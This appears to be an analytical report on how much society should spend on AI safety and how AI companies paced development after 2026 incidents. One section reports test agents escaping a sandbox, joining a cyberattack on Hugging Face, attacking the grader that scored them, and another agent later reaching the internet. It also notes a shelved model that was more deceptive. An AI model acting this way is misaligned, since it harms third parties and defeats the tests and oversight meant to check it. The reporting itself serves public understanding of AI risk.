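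Awareness may also come too late to have much effect. Fox argues that companies expect public scrutiny to increase, which gives them a reason to make themselves hard to restrain before it does. They can become too important to the economy to be allowed to fail, tie themselves to the military, or use AI to speed up their own research until governments can't keep pace. Fox thinks competition and the instinct to protect one's organisation are enough to cause this, even without bad intentions. If Fox is right, the later a given warning sign came, the weaker the response would be.

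### Can safety work defeat itself?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk infer from the loop that safety work that prevents small incidents also prevents the alarm those incidents would have caused. They argue that incidents are survivable until AI systems are able to take over, and that a large one might persuade governments to agree on a treaty. Work that makes today's agents behave better could therefore be useless or slightly harmful. On this view, companies would ideally leave some protective measures off until systems are capable enough to need them. Wei Dai makes a similar argument that solving legible problems brings deployment closer, but the harm in this case comes from reducing public alarm.

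In the toy model, the argument depends on how companies' safety effort responds to incidents. Danger starts at 4, company effort at 2 and incidents at 2 per year, and a charity then adds 1 unit of safety work. If people tolerate a fixed rate of incidents, companies cut their own effort by 1 unit, which cancels out the charity's work. If company effort is proportional to incidents, companies cut back by only 0.44, so total effort still rises by 0.56. The argument is therefore strongest if society responds well to danger, an assumption that doesn't fit well with pessimism.

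A bigger problem is that the plan to switch on protection later requires someone to know when AI systems are about to become capable of a takeover. People who make the argument concede that they don't know when this will be and that it could be soon. Protective measures also take practice, so a company that first tries to monitor a dangerous agent on the day it needs to will probably do it badly.

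Some safety work also creates warning signs. A company that monitors its agents will notice an escape attempt it would otherwise have missed, and a good test can expose a model's deception without anyone getting hurt. Neglect does not reliably produce the large, instructive incident that the argument depends on. It may produce a series of small incidents, each leading to a quick patch, or one that mainly impresses investors.

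The argument gives donors a reason to prefer research that exposes problems or that companies would not pay for, but a much weaker reason to leave a known fault unfixed.

### What would a society that saw the risk spend?

The loop describes what people are likely to do, and it could settle at almost any level. Economists have instead asked how much a society should spend on safety if it understood the risk. Their proposals provide a standard for judging actual spending.

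Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US agencies already place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by restricting their activity.

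In Jones's model, people divide their income each year between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of ten years. The baseline assumptions are:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything to prevent it.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
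- People care about their own lives and place no value on future generations.

The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people give even modest weight to the next generation, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. As a rough test, spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the years available, and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years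 of GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the calculation. The baseline budget would be nearly eight times what companies worldwide invested in AI in 2025, and perhaps one or two thousand people specialise in AI safety. Nobody has seen what even $100 billion a year of safety research would achieve. Jones also assumes that AI development goes ahead, so people in the model can't reduce the risk by waiting. But in the pandemic Americans mostly gave up economic activity, which is closer to a delay than to a research budget. A society that responded to AI as it did to Covid-19 might slow AI development rather than spend 4% of GDP on alignment research.

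Jones's model is one argument for spending more, and Shulman and Thornley give another in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future.

A break-even analysis calculates how much good a programme would have to do to justify its cost, which avoids having to estimate the risk. RAND's 2026 analysis applies this method to a $10 billion national programme of research on trustworthy AI. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the analysis tests whether such an investment could be justified across a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

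Safety spending can break even with only a small reduction in risk. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $10 billion programme would break even on extinction risk alone if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 340,000. For a disaster that killed nobody but cost $1 trillion, it would need to lower the chance by one percentage point. These figures don't show that a programme would achieve such reductions, or that it would do more good than another use of the money.

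Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, writing in *Science* in 2024, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They based this figure on their judgment of the problem's size, without a formal calculation. It amounts to far fewer dollars than Jones's figure but would still be a major change for the companies. In the earlier formula, a one-third share requires b to be half of a. Anthropic's reported 6% of research compute for safety puts b at about 0.064 times a, so b would have to rise nearly eightfold.

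| Benchmark | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline (15.8% of GDP) | United States | $4.6 trillion per year |
| Jones, average of simulations (8.1% of GDP) | United States | $2.3 trillion per year |
| Jones, 1% of GDP | United States | $290 billion per year |
| RAND, programme under analysis | United States | $10 billion in total |
| Fox, 1% of government research budgets | 11 countries | almost $4 billion per year |

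Fox's figure comes from a proposal for a Global Alignment Fund, which was meant to be cheap enough for governments to accept while the public was paying little attention. Even so, Fox estimated that it would raise world spending on alignment almost tenfold from its early 2025 level.

### Where the money would come from

A company that gives safety research a larger share of its compute has to take that compute from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capabilities research delays dangerous systems and gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the benefits that customers would get from better models. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

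Whether a company should take compute for safety only from customers, or from capabilities research as well, depends on how much customers would gain from its finished frontier model. If they would gain a great deal, delaying the model would sacrifice too much, so the compute should come only from customers. Otherwise, some should also come from capabilities research. With Gan's baseline numbers, taking compute from customers and using most of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Also cutting capabilities research would lower it by less than one additional percentage point.

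These percentages depend on an assumed relationship between safety research and risk, so they are not forecasts. But the result suggests that when danger becomes visible, a society could greatly raise its safety share, delay very little, and still gain a lot. It also means customers would have to accept slower or more expensive AI services, which companies competing for those customers would be reluctant to impose.

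Economic growth could make people more willing to pay for safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that as people get richer, giving up some consumption hurts them less and the future they stand to lose becomes more valuable. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, giving up $1,000 lowers the wellbeing of a person with $20,000 about five times as much as it lowers that of a person with $100,000. Faster growth also shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology.

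In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. They assume that some dangerous technology already exists, so stopping growth would not be safe either. Their result is about technology in general and does not show whether AI is now advancing faster than the safest rate.

The argument about wealth also assumes that someone can choose safety on everyone's behalf. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of earlier work on the same model, objected that fear of falling behind can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. AI companies, for example, have become much richer but are still racing each other.

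### Why actual spending may stay far below the benchmarks

Jones's model has a single decision-maker who bears all the costs and gets all the benefits. No company is in that position, and Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that each believes slowing down alone would change nothing. Industry insiders similarly told Mills (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would raise the share spent on safety without relying on any company to volunteer.

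Countries face a version of the same problem. Jones's rough test gives 3 for the United States, but a smaller country's whole GDP would buy less safety research. If the effect is proportional to the size of the economy, the result is below 1 for any country with less than a third of US GDP. Such a country would spend nothing if it acted only for its own citizens, even with a perfect understanding of the risk. On this estimate, nearly every country would leave the spending to the United States and China.

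In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) looked at what governments have spent on a comparable danger, asteroids. An asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one protects the whole world. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, but initially provided little money. Serious work on deflecting them began only in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

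Chevalier estimates that the programme cost at most $3 billion and halved the risk to Americans from asteroids, preventing about 4,000 expected deaths over ten years. This works out to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies. The halving is Chevalier's guess. If the programme removed only a tenth of the risk, the implied value would be about $3.7 million per life, still half of Jones's figure.

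In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all, so lack of public support does not explain the gap. People can favour protection in general without noticing whether the budget is a tenth of what it should be. Free-riding also plays a part, since hardly any country outside the United States and Europe spends a meaningful amount.

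Governments can spend too little on AI research even when they want to win a race. In 2021 a US national commission recommended that federal spending on non-defence AI research reach $16 billion by fiscal year 2025. Actual spending was about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. That total covered AI research of all kinds, which has far more powerful supporters than safety research does. A $10 billion safety programme would cost about three times as much as the entire 2025 budget for non-defence AI research.

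AI safety has some advantages over asteroid defence. The companies that create the danger are rich, can be sued, and suffer some of the losses when things go wrong. But AI risk is much harder for the public to judge. In February 2025 astronomers estimated a 3% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, then lowered the estimate after further observations. Chevalier doubts that voters can tell whether their government is spending enough on AI safety, where the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion.

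## What did AI companies do after the incidents of 2026?

The incidents of 2026 were the first real test of how AI companies respond when a danger appears outside the laboratory. Between July and November of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed training their most capable models for safety reasons. They slowed down by weeks, moved some staff to safety work, and kept releasing new models.

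### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI discovered the escaped agents on July 20 and shut them down. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the agents were trying to cheat on their tests.

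METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation of the attack in August. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cited it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the grader that scored its performance. This is a plain case of misalignment, because an agent that attacks its own grader is pursuing the score instead of the task. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

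Since the attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorized actions online, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Anthropic and Meta found similar breaches by their own agents. So every leading company had reason to think it could have been the company in the news.

OpenAI got a different kind of warning on August 7, within three weeks of seeing one of its models misbehave. Its tests could not rule out that Astra, another model it had not yet released, had "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

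Some of the pressure to respond came from employees of frontier AI companies, more than 1,000 of whom signed an open letter in favor of pacing. A letter doesn't stop any training by itself, but the signers are hard to replace, and AI companies compete fiercely to hire them.

### OpenAI paused twice

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could safely resume.

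In late July OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It disclosed the pause only on August 18, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

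The hold on the largest run lasted longer than the pause. It was still in force on August 26, according to The Rundown AI. If it began in late July with the other measures, it had lasted about four or five weeks by then.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It quantified only the compute overhead of monitoring, at 20%. Before July, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the system flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI can therefore expect many small interruptions as well as occasional large ones.

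Part of the slowdown came from a rule OpenAI had written before it saw the danger. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. However, the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

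The rule delayed Astra but did not prevent its release. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a delay of "several weeks" to parts of the model's development and release. Astra was on sale by September 11, at most five weeks after the August 7 warning. This is consistent with the framework, which calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level but does not forbid release.

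On September 20, another agent escaped during a test in which it was supposed to have no internet access. It found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. This was much less serious than the July attack, but it happened two months after OpenAI shut down the swarm and about a month after it announced better security. OpenAI disclosed the escape on September 25 and again paused training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models" also remained stopped, meaning that OpenAI was not running them.

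OpenAI paused twice, so accounts of its slowdown give different dates. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), written for TIME in August, describes the response to the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions a delay in September, which was the response to the second escape.

The length of the second pause is less certain because OpenAI set no end date. It would resume once it had confirmed the fix and its testers had tried again to break the system. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wrote that OpenAI's autumn slowdown lasted about six weeks, but gave no source. OpenAI released a new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the full halt probably lasted no more than two months.

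OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). That would make short stoppages a normal part of developing frontier models, much as airlines ground a type of aircraft until engineers have fixed a fault.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

By early September, people at the top of the industry were asking for someone to slow them down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers don't believe they can safely slow down alone, so they want governments, rivals or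 other institutions to restrain everyone.

Amodei's essay appeared that month. He had not supported a pause when people proposed one in 2023, because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that studying their alignment to learn about later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, so extra time could be useful.

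Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly, he thought, because of recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage, even if it was no more misaligned. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

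That is a forecast, and a rather alarming one. His plan for avoiding it has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
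3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Evaluators make it possible to check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't slow it down themselves. In September, Anthropic had not yet announced a postponement of its own. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Axios's September 13 headline, "AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes", was therefore premature, at least for Anthropic.

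OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. After Amodei's essay, he also backed pacing in public, saying that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported. He gave no date, limit or figure for the cost.

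### A model that OpenAI did not release

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called the decision one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behavior.

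Unlike the two pauses, this decision came after training. It protected customers and the public, but OpenAI kept whatever it had learned from building the model.

Shelving the model was a real commercial sacrifice, though a fairly short one. OpenAI lost an October launch and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months for a successor. OpenAI had also spent compute and staff time on the shelved model that it could not earn back through sales.

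### Anthropic's measures in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

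Some news reports, such as Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), described a pause in general release. Amodei himself referred to pretraining, so the delay postpones the model's creation as well as its sale. Smaller internal research and development projects continue, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

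"At least six weeks" could mean a delay of about six weeks, if Anthropic had planned to start in the second half of November and now starts early in January. It could also mean 13 weeks, if Anthropic had planned to start on November 1 and now starts on January 31.

No incident prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model. Amodei said publicly that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is a different kind of evidence from OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI stopped because its safeguards had failed, and almost any company would have to fix a flaw that let its agents attack other people's computers. Anthropic stopped four months after the worst incident, which had happened at another company. If visible danger can make a company slow down before it has its own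 disaster, the response could be larger than OpenAI's record alone suggests.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for each new model that "advances the frontier". Lotz reported that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The rule does not cover safety research, and staff can still use older models for capabilities research during the wait.

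Amodei thinks such steps can affect other companies too. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for embedded evaluators or safety teams. It seems less likely to work for long delays, because a rival that copies them gives up time as well as money.

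He still opposes a full stop, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Most of the essay is about legislation he wants, which would also bind his competitors.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These proposals concern future systems and did not postpone any training run.

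### What did not slow

The companies kept releasing models, and customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, respectively, in November.

These releases are consistent with real pauses. A company develops a model for months before selling it, so the models released from September to November mostly came from earlier work. If Anthropic starts a pretraining run in January instead of November, that would affect what it can release later in 2027, so nobody will be able to see the full effect of the delay for some time.

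Spending on chips and data centers also continued to grow. In November, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). On November 19, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. That was about eight times what Josh You estimates it spent on compute and infrastructure from July to September.

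Investors are unlikely to have put up that much if they expected a long halt. Developers order chips and build data centers well in advance, so a few weeks without a training run give them little reason to cancel orders or construction. The hardware keeps arriving during a pause and can be used when training resumes.

### Was the slowdown just convenient?

Sceptics point out that OpenAI was short of compute when it began to talk about slowing down. Siddiqui reported on September 11 that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan. A company that is short of compute gains something by training less, since it looks responsible and can use the chips to serve paying customers.

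The chip shortage may help explain Altman's remarks in September, but it doesn't explain the pauses very well. OpenAI stopped training in July, before it had released the model that caused the shortage. Its second pause came five days after an agent escaped. It also halted much of its research and spent a good deal of engineering time on security, which a company trying only to free up chips would have had little reason to do. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's own answer, that safety must determine the company's speed, not business pressure. He would presumably say this whatever the reason for the pauses, so their timing is better evidence.

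A second suspicion is that the leading companies want protection from their rivals. A company that slows down alone lets the others catch up, but if they all slow down together, the leaders keep their places and spend less on the race. Amodei openly acknowledges this advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also accepts that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. Competition law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to compete less.

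An agreement that benefits the companies can still make everyone safer. If competition is what makes AI development dangerous, any remedy will reduce competition, which will tend to benefit the leading companies. The suspicion of self-interest also fits Anthropic's delay poorly, because Anthropic delayed without an agreement that bound anyone else.

A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic would be presenting its ordinary schedule as a delay. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that someone inside the company would expose any trick. A third thought Anthropic would not give up people's trust for such a small gain.

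Young's reply is more convincing about outright lies than about generous descriptions of a delay. Staff would probably notice if Anthropic secretly started pretraining in December. But they might not object if the company called a delay "at least six weeks" when two of those weeks would have been lost anyway to late chips or unfinished data. Embedded evaluators could help by comparing the original schedule with what happened.

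The measures also require sacrifices that a publicity exercise would avoid. Dearnaley pointed to the researchers whom Anthropic moved out of capabilities work, and argued that the company's behavior makes sense given its beliefs. To illustrate, he supposed Anthropic thinks that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then be a mistake even for a very worried company, while asking everyone to slow down would make sense. If his reasoning is right, any company will limit how long it waits by itself, giving up some of its lead but trying not to lose all of it.

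Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more critical of the strategy behind this. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate". He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

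How much delay to expect next depends on why companies slowed down. If they lacked chips, they will speed up when the chips arrive, but if their agents kept escaping, the delays should grow as the agents become more dangerous. OpenAI's pauses fit the second explanation better so far, though two pauses are weak evidence.

### The size of the response

| Measure | What the company held back | Length |
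|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until at least August 26 |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from September 25 | Training and running its most capable models | Probably 2 months at most |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | At most 2 months until a successor |
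| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of new frontier models in capabilities research | 14 days per model |

These delays can't simply be added up, because OpenAI's summer measures overlapped and a company that can't run one experiment can often run another. A two-week pause in one kind of training may therefore delay the next model by less than two weeks, or by more if staff spend the following month rebuilding the systems they need. OpenAI's total delay for the year is probably between a few weeks and three months, and Anthropic's is six weeks or a little more.

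Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, and 12% to 23% of the 6 to 12 months that he gives as the usual upper limit of the US lead over Chinese models.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. This doesn't make him inconsistent, because he was describing what a coordinated effort could achieve, and Anthropic acted alone. But it suggests how much less his company was willing to do by itself than he, the most safety-minded chief executive in the industry, considers useful.

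The staff move is harder to express as a percentage because we would need to know how many technical staff Anthropic has. A hundred people would be 10% of 1,000 technical staff, or 4% of 2,500. A hundred is also equal to about a sixth of McAleese's estimate of all full-time technical safety researchers in 2025. However, some of the people Anthropic moved will work on ordinary computer security, and those new to alignment research will need time to become good at it.

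OpenAI also shifted resources toward safety in August, according to Heath. When it moved research into its more secure systems, it put safety and alignment work first in the queue. This shift is difficult to compare with Anthropic's without knowing how many people or chips were involved.

Anthropic's move of staff to safety work may matter more than its delay. Suppose a company has 1,500 technical staff, of whom 150 work on safety, and is one year away from a dangerous capability. Moving another 100 people to safety raises the safety share from 10% to 17% and increases the safety work done in that year by about two thirds. A six-week delay gives the original team 12% more time. The delay would have to last eight months to add as much safety work as the staff move.

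## Will governments and voters impose a longer delay?

Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Although he may be right about the ethics, the gap suggests that a long delay will need someone who can bind every company.

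### Why companies can't just agree to wait

Competition law makes it risky for companies to restrict each other by agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when rivals agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, saying such arguments belong in Congress. The society had argued that engineers who won work on price might cut corners. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required.

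No court has ruled on an agreement to slow down AI. US companies could probably share security findings or use the same safety tests lawfully, while an agreement not to train a larger model before June would be much harder to defend. But they can legally lobby together for a law that restricts them all.

### From the 2023 letter to the requests of 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused in response, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched his own AI company,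 xAI, that summer.

In October 2023, President Biden responded to that year's wider alarm about AI by ordering developers to report very large training runs to the government. The order did not require them to delay training, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

By 2026, some of the people asking for a slowdown worked at the companies that would have to slow down. In an open letter that summer, more than 1,000 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Their request was more modest than the 2023 letter's, and they did not ask anyone to stop training by a particular date.

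Amodei asked for more as the year went on. In June he wanted mandatory tests for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he called for pacing, and in November he proposed a law that could stop a company from training a model at all.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, and Demis Hassabis, who had recently stepped down as head of Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Around June, one skeptic had told Scientific American that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang disagreed with the essay, and officials in Washington then called the idea a hoax. An endorsement carries little risk while no law is likely to follow, so these statements are weak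 evidence of how the companies would lobby on an actual bill.

### What governments have done so far

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

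The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

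The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. That is a direct response to the Hugging Face breach. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even if an auditor concluded that a model was dangerous, none of the published commitments would oblige the company to stop training it. The Accord could raise the safety share a little, but it does not limit the pace of development.

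The administration's plan to test models before release comes closer to a delay. In June, Trump ordered officials to create it, and in August the leading companies agreed to it at a White House meeting. The administration has kept the text private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer can choose to hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The plan reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

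During the review, the government would reportedly keep the model in a secure environment and limit access by the developer's own staff. This could work like a waiting period of up to 30 days, about twice as long as Anthropic's. But officials told companies to submit models that are almost ready to launch, and by then a company may have used the model in its own research for months. In that case, the review would do little about recursive self-improvement. It might also delay sales by less than 30 days, since the company could run its own final tests at the same time.

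Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Race officials can penalize a driver who overtakes, but nobody has that power over AI developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the government is acquiring it, and described the review to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, a future administration could make a 30-day review much longer without a new law.

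The binding US rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law limits how fast developers can train models. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it.

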